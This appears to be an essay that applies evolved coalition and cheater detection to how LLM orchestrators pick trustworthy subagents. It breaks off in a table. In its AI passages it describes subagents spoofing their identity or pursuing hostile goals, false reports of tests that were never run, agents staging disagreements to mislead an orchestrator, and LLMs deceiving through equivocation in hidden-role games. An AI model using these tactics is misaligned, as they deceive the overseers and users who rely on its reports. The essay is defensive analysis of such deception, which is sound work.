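# Evolved coalition detection and deception as a model for how AI agents identify trustworthy partners

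## The problem of deciding whom to trust

Coalition detection is the ability to work out which members of a social group support one another. People also notice partners who take a benefit and give nothing back, read accents and badges as marks of membership, and sometimes fake those marks. Evolutionary psychologists and biologists explain all these abilities as solutions to the problem of finding partners who will cooperate and avoiding those who only seem cooperative. LLM agents (large language models that act over several steps, using tools or messages to other agents) have begun to face a version of this problem because they delegate work to other agents and act on the results. The evolved solutions may help predict how these agents will choose partners and help design agents that choose well, though the comparison does not hold in every respect.

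Take a forager first. The Ju/'hoansi live in the Kalahari, on both sides of the border between Namibia and Botswana, and in the early 1970s many of them still lived mainly by hunting and gathering. Their insurance against hard times was hxaro, a kind of partnership that two people kept up with gifts of beadwork, arrows or clothing. A family in trouble could go and live with a hxaro partner elsewhere. Wiessner and Huang (2022), in *A 44-y perspective on the influence of cash on Ju/‘hoansi Bushman networks*, report that in 1974 the average adult had 15 such partners, all blood relatives, living anywhere from 2 to 200 km away, and spent 4.4 months of the year staying with them. Returns came late, and no rule fixed their size. So anyone choosing a partner had to judge whether a person several days' walk away would help in some future bad year, and the main thing to go on was a history of mutual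 support. (Some people kept up unproductive partnerships anyway, on the ground that "useless people often have good children".)

The other case is a coding agent. Tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support an arrangement, described in *MS-Eval* (2026), in which a main agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into pieces and gives each piece to a subagent. The subagent works in a separate context with a short list of permitted tools and returns a result, and the orchestrator decides what to act on. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built test cases in which the orchestrator must decide which subagents to trust. In one, a user asks for more disk space, and the installed cleaning tool contains a script that deletes every cache directory. The orchestrator has four subagents, one with a risky goal and three that serve the user. At the start, it sees only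 each subagent's displayed identity, such as its model, its tier or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family, and an attacker may have falsified that identity. The orchestrator has to decide who inspects the script and who gets permission to run it.

According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), an AI agent with a task can do it alone or give it to a subagent whose abilities it fully knows, an outside agent it has come to trust, or an unfamiliar one. A forager has fairly similar options, and can hunt alone, turn to close family, call on an old partner or take a chance on a new one.

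### When trust pays

The simplest model of the choice is the donation game. Each of two players can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* gives the payoffs, which for player A are these:

| | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | b − c | −c |
| A does not help | b | 0 |

If the two play once and move at the same time, A has no reason to help, because A is better off by c if it does nothing, whatever B does. Trust matters only when B's help depends on A's, because A moves first or because the two will meet again.

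Suppose A moves first, and let p be the probability that B returns the help. If B does, A has a net gain; if B doesn't, A has a loss. Helping pays on average when

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss.

If the helper gives up 1 and receives a return worth 3, the gain is 3 − 1 = 2. If nothing is returned, the loss is 1. The condition becomes 2p > 1 − p, so p must exceed 1/3. In general, the threshold is c/b, where c is what the helper gives up and b is the value of the return.

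The sociologist James S. Coleman arrived at the same rule by treating trust as a bet. Coleman's *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* describes a London banker who gets a call on a Friday afternoon from a Norwegian shipowner who needs £200,000 within half an hour. The banker arranges the money without a signature. The banker knew the possible loss exactly but could only estimate the gain from future business. If that business was worth £10,000, the loan was a good bet only if the shipowner was more than 95% likely to repay. That probability was the main unknown, which is why such bankers collect information about people.

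The threshold also explains why some kinds of help are easier to exchange than others. A hunter loses little by sharing meat from a large kill, since it would otherwise spoil, and a hungry neighbour gains a lot. Wiessner and Huang point out that giving cash usually costs the giver as much as it benefits the receiver. When b equals c, the threshold rises to 1, so a giver who is certain of a return only breaks even.

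The rule holds only if B gives nothing unless A helps. If B would have helped anyway with probability q, A's help raises the chance of B's help by only p − q, so A gains by helping only when (p − q) × b exceeds c. A partner who helps everybody regardless still benefits A, but A gains nothing by helping that partner.

Castelfranchi and Falcone, who study trust between software agents, object to reducing trust to a number. They describe it as a structure of beliefs and goals that requires the trusting party to have some theory of the other's mind. They have a point, because p combines whether a partner can help with whether it will. A subagent that fails because its task is too hard needs an easier task, whereas one that fails because somebody has given it a hostile goal should lose its permissions. Still, their account also ends in a degree of trust and a threshold for acting on it, so their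 objection is really about how an agent should arrive at p.

### Two errors, and what each one costs

An agent that decides under uncertainty will sometimes trust a cheat and sometimes refuse a cooperator. No threshold for trust eliminates both errors, because moving it to reduce one increases the other. The best threshold depends on how harmful each error is.

Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, argue that ancestral humans lost little by wasting a favour on someone they would never meet again, but lost a lot by snubbing someone who would have been a partner for life. Suppose that in the donation game a good partner keeps exchanging help for ten rounds, and A can walk away after the first failure. The gain from trusting a good partner is now 20 and the loss from trusting a bad one is still 1. With these numbers, trusting is better on average whenever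 p exceeds 1/21, a little under 5%, so a sensible forager would give nearly everyone a first chance.

Deleting files requires much more trust. If the user gains 2 from a subagent's help and loses 100 from a wrongly deleted directory, the orchestrator needs p above 98%. The same orchestrator can reasonably let an unknown subagent draft an email, because the user can discard a bad draft. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the task features that should determine how much control the delegating agent keeps. The right level of suspicion therefore depends on both the partner and the task.

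An agent also learns less from refusing a cooperator than from trusting a cheat. The cheat's behavior often reveals the mistake, but a refusal usually leaves no evidence that it was wrong, so an agent that starts out too suspicious may never discover that it is.

*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) distinguishes biased choices from biased beliefs, either of which can produce lopsided behaviour when some errors do more harm than others. An agent may correctly estimate how trustworthy people are and act generously because misplaced generosity does little harm. Or it may overestimate how trustworthy they are. The two agents behave alike until the stakes change. Then the first adjusts its behaviour, while the second still relies on its overestimate, even in a task where a mistake would be disastrous.

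Besides trusting or refusing, a party can often check. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) adds this option to Coleman's rule by letting the party handing over a task pay to monitor the other. Monitoring in James's model is imperfect, but the example here assumes a perfect check to simplify the arithmetic. In the earlier game, with a cost of 1 and a return of 3, if A can pay 0.25 to learn for certain what B will do, checking beats plain trust when p is below 3/4 and beats refusal when p is above 1/8. Checking is worth most when p is exactly 1/3, where A would otherwise be indifferent between trusting and refusing.

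### Coalitions, markers and cheats

So far only A has been choosing, but when everyone in a population is looking for partners, each agent also wants to be chosen. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* describes two tasks that follow from this, recognising good cooperators and convincing them that one is a good cooperator too. Because agents need to convince others, they have a reason to advertise themselves, and some have a reason to lie.

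A coalition is a set of agents who support one another, especially against others. In *Groups in Mind*, Tooby and Cosmides define it more broadly as individuals who coordinate to reach a common goal and share what they gain. They use "alliance" for pairs and small groups that mainly help their members win conflicts. Coalitions matter to a would-be partner because they change p. Someone who is reliable towards their friends may be no use to those friends' enemies.

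A marker, or tag, is an observable feature, such as an accent, a badge or a model name, that others take as a sign of group membership. Cooperators can use a shared marker to find each other as long as it continues to indicate who will cooperate.

Markers may be cues or signals. A cue is any feature that carries information, while a signal is produced to inform or influence. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) sets out the stricter test that biologists use for signals. The sender's behaviour must have evolved because of its effect on receivers, and the receivers' response must have evolved too. A predator's height is a cue because it warns prey but did not evolve to warn them. A dog's bared teeth began as a cue, a by-product of preparing to bite, and evolved into a signal of threat. A subagent's response time is a cue to what sort of model is running, and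 its name on the orchestrator's list is a signal.

A cheater takes the benefit of an exchange and intentionally fails to meet its requirement. This definition follows *Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2005), which describes an exchange as a rule of the form "if you accept a benefit from X, then you must satisfy X's requirement". The paper excludes accidents because an honest mistake is weak evidence of what the partner will do next time. Whether an LLM intends anything is open to dispute, but the same reasoning applies to AI agents. A subagent that reports results for tests it never ran, and would do so again in the same circumstances, is a worse partner than one that ran the tests and misread the output.

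A mimic displays a group's marker without having the disposition that others take it to indicate. The term comes from biology, where, as *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* explains, a harmless species may copy the looks of a poisonous one and so fool a third. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* notes that mimicry in animals works less well as mimics become more common relative to what they copy. For a group's marker, we can use the trust threshold to calculate how common is too common. Suppose real members always return help and mimics never do. If the threshold is 1/3, the marker is worth relying on until two thirds of those who show it are mimics, but if the threshold is 98%, it stops being worth relying on once 2% are.

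Some mimics are also cheaters, but a subagent using a false name may do excellent work, and many cheaters are genuine members of the group they exploit.

### What it means to call an ability evolved

Calling a mental ability evolved means claiming that natural selection shaped it because it solved a recurring problem. An ability can be useful without having evolved in this sense. Reading, for example, is far too recent for selection to have produced a specialized mechanism for it. Cosmides and Tooby accept that social exchange might also be a side effect of some other capacity, such as general intelligence, and they ask for evidence of design. Finding it involves stating the problem exactly, working out what features any good solution must have, and looking for those features in people while testing rival explanations.

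Game theory describes the problem of trust in exchange. In a population whose members help everybody, a newcomer that accepts help and never returns it gets the benefit b and gives nothing, so its kind multiplies and the helpers die out. A population whose members help only those who help back can resist the newcomer, but only if its members can tell who helps back. Lasting exchange therefore requires some way of detecting cheats, and psychologists have run many experiments to find out whether people have a specialised one.

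Some kinds of evidence that an ability to detect cheats evolved are stronger than others. Finding the ability in every culture fits the evolutionary account, but it fits ordinary learning nearly as well, since people everywhere meet cheats. The evidence is stronger if the ability works on unfamiliar rules that people couldn't have practised, or if people do well on exchange problems and badly on other problems with the same logical form. Comparisons between species also help. Tooby and Cosmides note that strong coalitions reaching beyond close kin are conspicuous in chimpanzees, dolphins and humans, and they infer that such coalitions require difficult mental work.

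Critics have long accused evolutionary psychology of dividing the mind into sealed, automatic modules of the kind the philosopher Jerry Fodor described. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, reply that the field means only functional specialisation, meaning that the mind contains different mechanisms that do different jobs. Some critics find that claim so weak that it is banal, but it is about enough for a comparison with AI. It describes a mechanism by its inputs and outputs, and one can describe an LLM agent the same way without assuming that it resembles a brain.

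An evolved mechanism can also misfire because, as Krasnow and Delton stress, it works with the information that was reliably available in the past. For example, a taste for calorie-dense food helped people when such food was scarce but is bad for them now.

### Three ways the evolved case could bear on AI

LLMs learn from human writing, which is full of loyalty, betrayal and suspicion of outsiders. They might pick up human group psychology from it without having faced the evolutionary pressures that produced that psychology. If so, the evolved account would predict what a model's biases look like (perhaps a preference for agents that share its label) but give no reason to expect them to be useful. Later training could also produce such a preference, so researchers would have to trace it back to the text to show that it came from human writing.

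AI agents could also come under the same pressures themselves. The argument against unconditional helpers requires designs that vary, payoffs that depend on how partners behave, and copying of whatever does well, but it doesn't require genes. A firm that keeps the agents that earn the most and drops the rest could meet all these conditions, and so could a training run that rewards agents for their results against one another. It is doubtful how far this describes current systems. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda of their own, but expect that to change if agents come to trade for many different people whose aims the other side can't see.

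Designers can copy or avoid human solutions regardless of what LLMs have absorbed or what pressures they are under. Tomašev and colleagues do this with human organisations. They borrow from aviation the idea of an authority gradient, a gap in rank so steep that the junior person keeps quiet about a mistake, and suggest that a subagent inclined to please may likewise fail to challenge a bad request. Avoiding a human solution can be as useful as copying one. It made sense for people to attend to accents because an accent takes years to acquire, but anyone with access to the list of subagents can change a displayed name in a second. A designer can hide the names, as Mao and colleagues do in one of the conditions they test. For some tasks, a designer can also make the partner's character nearly irrelevant. Foragers could not verify a promise of help in the next drought, but if a computer can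 check a proof or a piece of code from start to finish, the orchestrator can accept it from an unknown agent.

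## Working out who is allied with whom

When an agent can't fully check a partner's work, knowing who the partner is allied with helps. People seem to work out strangers' alliances without trying, after listening to them talk for a few minutes. Most of the evidence comes from memory experiments, but the design of the best-known one could not support its conclusion.

### What mistakes in memory reveal

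Asking people how they sort others into groups is unreliable, since they may not know and, where race is involved, may not want to tell. The memory confusion method, which Taylor, Fiske and colleagues developed in 1978, infers the groups from people's mistakes. It goes like this:

1. The experimenter tells participants that they will watch a conversation and should form an impression of the speakers, without mentioning a memory test.
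2. Photographs of eight speakers appear one at a time, each with something the speaker said. Every speaker makes three statements, 24 in all.
3. Participants spend a minute on an unrelated task, such as listing state capitals, so that they can't rehearse what they have just read.
4. All eight photographs appear together. The 24 statements come back in random order, and participants have to click on whoever made each one.

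The test is hard enough that participants in one experiment in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin* (Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby, 2014) got 70% of the answers wrong, compared with the 87.5% expected from guessing. Researchers can use the errors to infer how participants categorized the speakers. Someone who sorted the speakers by sex will confuse two women more often than a woman and a man, while someone who never registered their sex will make both mistakes equally often.

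Some kinds of mistake are more likely by chance than others. If two basketball teams of four each have two Black and two white players, a participant who picks the wrong player has seven wrong choices, and only one shares both the real speaker's team and race. Two share only the team, two share only the race, and two share neither. To correct for this, researchers have usually halved the counts for the three larger sets. They then subtract the errors that cross a category from the errors that stay within it.

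Researchers usually summarize the result as an effect size, r = √(t² / (t² + df)), where t measures the average difference relative to how much it varies between participants, and df is the number of participants minus one. In one condition of *Can race be erased?* (Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides, 2001), 52 participants made an average of 6.92 errors within a team and 2.31 across teams. That gave t = 9.20 and r = √(84.6 / 135.6) = 0.79, a strong tendency to sort the players by team. An r near 0 would mean that the errors had nothing to do with teams.

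### Race as a guess about alliance

Earlier experiments had suggested that people sort strangers by race, sex and age in any setting. Even when psychologists changed the topic of conversation, the instructions or the demands on participants' attention, participants' errors still reflected race. Kurzban and colleagues doubted that people could have evolved to sort others by race. Ancestral hunter-gatherers travelled on foot and rarely moved home by more than 40 miles, so they would almost never have met anyone we would now assign to another race. They did meet people of both sexes and different ages, as well as rival coalitions.

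On this alliance account, the mind looks for features that predict who will side with whom, and people notice race because they grew up in societies where race predicts alliances. If this is right, people should rely on race less once they see that it doesn't match the sides in front of them. They should still notice sex, because it mattered to our ancestors for many reasons besides alliances.

Kurzban and colleagues showed students an argument between two racially mixed basketball teams that had been in a fight the season before. At first all the players wore the same colour, so only their words showed which team they were on ("you were the ones that started the fight"). The effect size for how strongly participants tracked each category was 0.31 for team and 0.67 for race. When each team had its own shirt colour, the effect for team rose to 0.79 and the effect for race fell to 0.49. With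 a new set of photographs, the effect for race fell from 0.57 to 0.15, too low to distinguish from zero. In a version with men and women on each team, the effect for sex fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. Participants in that version tracked both sex and team strongly, so the effect for race probably did not fall simply because tracking teams used up their attention.

Other researchers cited this paper more than a thousand times, usually as proof of the alliance account. Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis that racial categorization is a byproduct...*, showed that it proved no such thing. The teams were racially mixed in both conditions, and participants could tell them apart in both, from what the players said and because the two sides took turns. Only the shirts changed. To find out whether mixed teams make people rely less on race, one first has to measure how much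 they rely on it when there are no teams, and Kurzban and colleagues never did. (In their 2015 paper, *Constituents of political cognition*, Pietraszewski, Curry and colleagues had already pointed this out, in a parenthesis.)

Another problem was that the coloured shirts stayed visible during the memory test, so a participant could match a statement that sounded like one team to anyone in that team's colour without remembering who had spoken. This shortcut inflates the score for team and can lower other scores. Halving error counts also biased the effect sizes.

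Pietraszewski ran the missing comparison with 396 students and a better correction. In the baseline, the speakers wore shirts of two colours and talked about hostile events, but nothing suggested that they belonged to teams. Participants sorted them strongly by race (r = 0.75) and sex (r = 0.80), and hardly at all by shirt. Other participants saw the same faces and shirts presented as two rival teams playing football or basketball.

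The 2014 and 2015 studies also included baselines. In the 2014 baseline, volunteers from two charities, one that builds houses and one that works on nutrition, meet on a bus and chat amiably about their work. They all wear grey, so only their words reveal who works with whom. In the 2015 baseline, Republicans and Democrats give their views on subjects such as healthcare and gun control without arguing with each other. The table shows the effect sizes with and without an alliance.

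| Study | Alliance shown | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietraszewski and colleagues, 2014 | Charities, male speakers | 0.74 → 0.40 | 0.78 → 0.75 (men and women) |
| | Charities, female speakers | 0.50 → 0.08 | |
| Pietraszewski and colleagues, 2015 | Parties, badges visible at recall | 0.78 → 0.44 | 0.86 → 0.80 |
| | Parties, partisan statements at recall | 0.78 → 0.56 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Pietraszewski, 2021 | Football teams | 0.75 → 0.53 | 0.80 → 0.82 |
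| | Basketball teams | 0.75 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.71 |
| | Basketball teams, shirts visible at recall | 0.75 → −0.07 | 0.80 → 0.62 |

Race fell further than sex in every comparison. The 2021 paper gives the fall for race in the ordinary basketball condition as 0.39 in one place and 0.26 in another. Subtracting the r values directly is safer and gives 0.26, compared with 0.09 for sex. The bottom row exaggerates the effect because Pietraszewski deliberately left in the shirt-matching shortcut to see how much difference it made. He puts the true effect between that row and the two above it. The 2014 and 2015 studies used the old halving correction, so their exact figures are doubtful, but the 2021 study found the same pattern without it.

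The party study also tested age, which stayed high (0.88 without parties, 0.81 and 0.82 with them), as the alliance account predicts.

A visible difference that cuts across race does not always have the same effect. Pietraszewski and colleagues dressed half the speakers in bright red and half in bright yellow, without suggesting that the colours meant anything, and participants' sorting by race did not fall significantly. They also describe an experiment by Sack in which half the speakers had a large birthmark on their faces. Participants ignored the birthmark when they read that it came from a harmless gene, but sorted strongly by it when they read that it marked the speakers' alliances.

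People also seem to think of an alliance mainly when it is relevant. In the charity study, every participant heard enough to work out who belonged to which charity. With male speakers, sorting by charity reached 0.36 when the statements in the memory test were about one charity's particular work, but only 0.05 when they could have come from either charity. This makes sense for people who belong to many coalitions at once, since a colleague's allies at work may not predict whom that colleague will back in a family quarrel.

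Together these studies make a good case that people use race partly as a guess about alliance. They are weaker evidence that people evolved an ability specifically for tracking alliances. A general learner that relied on whichever features had predicted behaviour in the past would also stop using race once race no longer predicted anything, and it might keep using sex and age because experience had shown that they matter in many other ways. The studies also come from overlapping teams, and the 2001, 2014 and 2021 experiments all used students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They measure only how people sort strangers in memory over a few minutes, so they may not show how people treat them.

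### A group as a set of roles in a conflict

None of this explains what people take an alliance to be. Many definitions of a group rely on words like "we" or "support", which already presuppose the idea of a group, so an engineer couldn't use them to build a machine that recognises groups. Pietraszewski (2022), in *Toward a computational theory of social groups*, proposes a definition that avoids this problem, at least for groups in conflict.

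Suppose A attacks B, where an attack can be anything that imposes a cost. If a third agent, C, gets drawn in, then C either attacks or comes under attack, and the other party is either A or B. That leaves four possibilities:

| Type | A attacks B, then... | Who belongs together |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | C attacks B | A and C |
| Defence | C attacks A | B and C |
| Generalisation | A attacks C | B and C |
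| Displacement | B attacks C | A and C |

On this theory, regarding two agents as members of one group means expecting them to fill the paired roles in the last column. One incident isn't enough to show that two agents are allied, because C might attack A out of outrage at the attack on B without having any tie to B. Two agents count as a group to the extent that all four patterns occur or seem likely to.

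Everything else that people associate with groups, such as sitting together, dressing alike or sharing opinions, is a cue that helps predict these roles. Pietraszewski compares students gathered to take a test with students gathered to burn the books of a scapegoated minority. Both sets of students are in one place doing the same thing, but only the book burning gives an observer much idea of who will side with whom. The theory extends to large groups because a whole set of agents can fill a single role, so an observer can treat Germany and Japan in the Second World War as two allies without tracking millions of soldiers.

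The theory also predicts that a bystander, C, can affect whether A attacks B even before C does anything. If C is A's ally, C may join in, or B may hit back at C instead of A, and either helps A. If C is B's ally, A may face a counterattack or a second opponent. So A should be more willing to attack when its own ally is watching.

All four rows of the table follow one rule, which is that the two agents who belong together have each clashed with the third. This suggests that something simpler may lie underneath, and Qi, Vul and colleagues (2022), in *Triadic conflict "primitives" can be reduced to welfare trade-off ratios*, argue that it does. They suppose that an agent's choices reflect its own payoff plus some fraction of the other agent's:

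u(A) = v(A) + λ(AB) × v(B).

Here u(A) is what A tries to maximise, v(A) and v(B) are the payoffs to A and B, and λ(AB) is the weight that A gives to B's welfare. A will sometimes accept a lower payoff to help B if this weight is positive, or to harm B if it is negative. For simplicity, Qi and colleagues assume that B gives A's welfare the same weight.

A's attack on B shows that the weight between them is negative. If C then attacks B, or B attacks C, the weight between B and C is also negative. Qi and colleagues infer a friendship between A and C using structural balance theory, which holds that relations among three parties tend to settle into a pattern where the product of the three signs is positive. Since two of the signs here are negative, the third should be positive, so A and C should value each other. The same steps give the right pair for defence and generalisation.

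An account based on weights also covers peaceful groups. Three agents who all help one another have three positive weights, and an observer can recognise them as a group before any of them has an enemy. This fits the charity study, in which people grouped the volunteers without seeing any attacks. Pietraszewski can reply that cooperation is a cue to who would take whose side in a fight, but that seems an indirect way to explain a friendly chat on a bus.

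Pietraszewski answers that a computer program also reduces to ones and zeros, and nobody would call that an explanation of the program. He adds that many species have relationships between pairs but far fewer have conflicts involving three or more parties, so an animal must need something besides weights to form coalitions. He has a point, because an observer cannot predict from the weights alone that A's quarrel with B will involve C. Qi and colleagues' version uses balance theory to make that prediction, but the theory describes only a tendency, since three firms bidding for one contract can all be enemies.

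The journal published other replies alongside the theory. Radkani, Thomas and Saxe point out that support can go one way, since nobody expects a small child to defend a parent in return. Allies on one issue may also be opponents on another, as when hunters and environmentalists both defend public access to wild land but disagree about animal rights. Levine and Philpot cite research on security-camera footage of street violence, in which bystanders are much more likely to calm a fight than to escalate it. They think acts of care may reveal group ties as well as attacks do. Pietraszewski accepts much of this and says he was describing only one part of how people represent groups. Ratner, Hamilton and Brewer complain that he offers no direct evidence, and he replies that researchers need a theory first to know what to look for. His reply is reasonable, but for now the four types are a proposal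 about the human mind.

### Reading an interaction log

An AI agent can use both ideas whether or not people do. Suppose an orchestrator supervises five coding agents who share a codebase. Each can block another's change, and the orchestrator has a log of what they did. (The example is invented and simplified.)

| Step | Event | Had the blocked change passed its tests? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash blocks Birch's change | Yes |
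| 2 | Cedar blocks Birch's change | Yes |
| 3 | Elm blocks Ash's change | Yes |
| 4 | Cedar blocks Elm's change | Yes |
| 5 | Fir blocks Birch's change | No |
| 6 | Fir blocks Cedar's change | No |
| 7 | Elm gives up 1 unit of its computing budget to save Birch 4 units | |

The orchestrator first looks for ordinary explanations. Fir blocked two changes that had failed their tests, as any competent reviewer would, so the orchestrator sets steps 5 and 6 aside. It would also set aside simple retaliation, where one agent blocks another that has just blocked it, because a quarrel between two agents is weak evidence about any others.

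It then goes through the remaining blocks in pairs, looking for two agents that have clashed with the same third agent:

- Steps 1 and 2 are the alliance type, since Ash blocks Birch and then Cedar blocks Birch. They link Ash with Cedar.
- Steps 1 and 3 are the defence type, since Ash blocks Birch and then Elm blocks Ash. They link Birch with Elm.
- Steps 2 and 4 are the generalisation type, since Cedar blocks Birch and then blocks Elm. They link Birch with Elm again.
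- Steps 3 and 4 are the defence type, since Elm blocks Ash and then Cedar blocks Elm. They link Ash with Cedar again.

The log therefore suggests two sides, Ash and Cedar against Birch and Elm, with Fir on neither. If the orchestrator had counted Fir's two blocks, it would have linked Fir once with Ash and once with Elm, who are on opposite sides. An agent that appears to ally with each side in turn is probably applying a rule.

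The four conflict types leave out acts of help, such as step 7, where Elm gives up 1 so that Birch gains 4. In Qi and colleagues' formula, helping is worthwhile only if λ × 4 is greater than 1, so λ, Elm's weight on Birch's welfare, must be above 1/4. In general, the weight must exceed c/b, the ratio that set the threshold for trust in the donation game. Elm could also be helping in order to get a favour later, in which case the weight may be lower, but the orchestrator would still have learned that Elm expects to keep dealing with Birch.

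Finally, the orchestrator should test whether Cedar and Ash are allied by predicting that Cedar will oppose Birch if Birch blocks a good change of Ash's. If Cedar supports the block, the orchestrator should doubt the alliance. Meanwhile, it can stop treating Cedar's approval of Ash's work as an independent opinion and send that work to Fir for review. It should also keep a separate tally for each kind of work, because agents that side with each other on code style may not do so on security.

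The procedure could go wrong with AI agents in ways that matter less with people. If Ash and Cedar are copies of one model, they may block the same change because of a shared blind spot, not loyalty. The orchestrator can test for this by showing Cedar some of Birch's and Ash's changes with the authors' names removed. If Cedar still objects to Birch's work and approves of Ash's, its objections are probably about the code. Agents that know how the orchestrator reads the log could also stage harmless disagreements with their allies. The orchestrator may also be biased if it can see the agents' names or model families, so it is better to hide these while it reads.

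A designer might also let an agent learn to recognise groups for itself. In their reply to Pietraszewski, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind suggested training neural networks by trial and error in environments with more conflict or more cooperation, then checking whether anything like his four types appears inside the networks.

### Games with a hidden enemy

The hardest case for an orchestrator is an agent that hides which side it is on. Researchers study this with hidden-role games, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. In Werewolf, a close variant of Mafia, the hidden players kill someone each night, and each day everyone argues and votes on whom to eliminate. In Avalon, players choose teams for a series of missions that hidden enemies can sabotage. In Among Us, crew members carry out tasks while impostors try to kill them. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous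 Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 study of Among Us, the game ends when the crew finishes its tasks or ejects every impostor, or when the impostors equal the crew in number.

DeepRole, which Serrino and colleagues presented in 2019, was an early success. It learned Avalon by playing against itself and worked out players' roles from their moves and votes, without any conversation. LLM agents also have to talk, so they can lie and be lied to.

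AI models appear to be better at lying than at detecting lies. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* reports that in earlier studies, models built for reasoning often excelled at deceiving other players but were worse at detecting deception, and that similar gaps appeared in Avalon, Werewolf and a text game called Hoodwinked. This would be a problem in an orchestrator, whose job is mostly detection. Some of the gap may come from the games, though. An impostor usually knows who everyone is and only has to avoid suspicion, while a crew member has no inside knowledge and has to identify the right suspect. We would have to compare the models with people playing the same roles to separate a weakness in the models from the difficulty of the role.

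The way LLM agents deceive also makes them hard to catch. *Lies We Can See* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) found that LLM agents playing Among Us equivocate far more than they tell outright lies. An agent that says it was "around the reactor earlier" may have said nothing false. Fact-checking each statement would miss most of this deception, which is one reason to look at whom an agent votes against and whom it protects.

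Votes can also mislead observers about who is allied. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) quotes the reasoning of an LLM agent in a game of Mafia. The agent noted that one player had voted against another, Kennedy, and that Kennedy seemed to repeat other players' questions without adding anything. It chose to vote against Kennedy as well. In a log, two votes against one player look just like Pietraszewski's alliance type, but the second voter may only have been following the first. To tell the difference, an observer would need to see whether the two keep voting together when neither can see the other's vote.

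Measuring how well an agent deceives is also difficult. For *Hidden in Plain Text*, researchers gave game transcripts to GPT-4-Turbo, now an old model, and asked it to name the two mafia players. The less often it succeeded, the better they judged the deception to be, but a low detection rate could also mean that the model was a poor detector. They also counted everything a mafia player said as a lie, which makes scoring easy but counts true remarks as lies.

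*AVCORP* (2026) mentions two methods that raised agents' win rates in Avalon. One, called recursive contemplation, has the agent think about what other players know and how they will take its words. The other has it search through possible sequences of moves. A higher win rate doesn't show that an agent has become better at spotting enemies, since it may have become better at hiding or persuading instead. *AVCORP* therefore offers training material for detection that labels deceptive tactics and explains what the speaker believes and wants others to believe.

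Another approach is to look for deception in a model's internal activity instead of in what it says. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso did this in 2025 with models playing Among Us, in work that *Lies We Can See* also describes. One of their tools was the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal numbers. An orchestrator could use a probe on subagents that its own operator runs, but it would rarely have the access needed to probe someone else's agent.

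An agent that plays these games well might still do badly on real tasks. *WOLF* (2025), which uses Werewolf to test deception, fixes the players, the mix of roles and the length of the debate to make the test repeatable, and warns that its results may not carry over to other settings. Werewolf players also know from the start that someone is an enemy, but an orchestrator has to decide whether there is one. If it suspects everyone, it will waste good agents.

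## Detecting partners who break agreements

An agent that belongs to no coalition can still be a bad partner if it cheats. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people have a specialised ability to spot cheaters. Much of the evidence comes from a four-card puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s.

### The selection task

In the plain version, every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, B, 2 and 5. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other. Participants decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

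Only a card with an A and a number other than 2 would break the rule. The A card might have another number on its back, and the 5 card might have an A, so both need turning over. The B card can't break the rule, and neither can the 2 card, because the rule allows other letters to be paired with a 2. Most people choose A and 2, or A alone.

The puzzle can also be about an exchange. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, describe a version by Cosmides in which the men of a tribe prize cassava root as an aphrodisiac, and any man who eats it must have a tattoo on his face. Each card stands for one man, with what he eats on one side and whether he has a tattoo on the other. Both rules have the form "if P, then Q", and the same two cards can reveal a violation:

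| Card | Letters and numbers | Cassava root | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | Eats cassava root | Yes |
| not-P | B | Eats molo nuts | No |
| Q | 2 | Has a tattoo | No |
| not-Q | 5 | Has no tattoo | Yes |

In *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) report that only 5–30% of people choose exactly the right two cards when the rule is descriptive, meaning that it makes a claim about the world. This rises to 65–80% when the rule is a social contract, which lets people take a benefit only if they meet a requirement, and breaking it would be cheating.

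Practice doesn't seem to explain the gap. People do badly on "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice", although both foods are familiar, and they do as well on bizarre contracts about tattoos as on ordinary ones. Children can detect cheats at three or four, the youngest age anyone has managed to test. The Shiwiar, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon, show the same pattern as people in industrial societies.

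### Removing the reasons to look for a cheat

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed a broader explanation, that people have a general way of reasoning about permissions. Whenever an action requires a precondition, people check those who took the action and those who didn't meet the precondition. Social contracts are permission rules, but so are many rules of etiquette and office procedure. If Cheng and Holyoak are right, people should reason well about all of them.

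Cosmides and colleagues wrote a series of permission rules that differed in whether a violation would reveal a cheat. Each participant solved one problem. In the first experiment, some students read that tribal elders had made a law requiring anyone going out at night to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle. Going out at night is a benefit for students. Others read the same law about staying home or taking out the garbage. A second experiment was set in a department store, where participants had to check either that a manager had approved large sales or that clerks had handled inventory forms properly.

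The third experiment kept one rule and changed the people who might break it. The rule was that only children living in Dover City could attend Dover High, an excellent school that the city's residents paid for through high taxes. Volunteers assigned the students to schools. Some participants read that the volunteers were mothers who had processed their own children's documents and might have cheated. Others read that the volunteers wanted revenge for the firing of a friend, or that they were helpful but absent-minded old ladies.

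| Rule | Version | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wear a red rock when... | going out at night | 80% |
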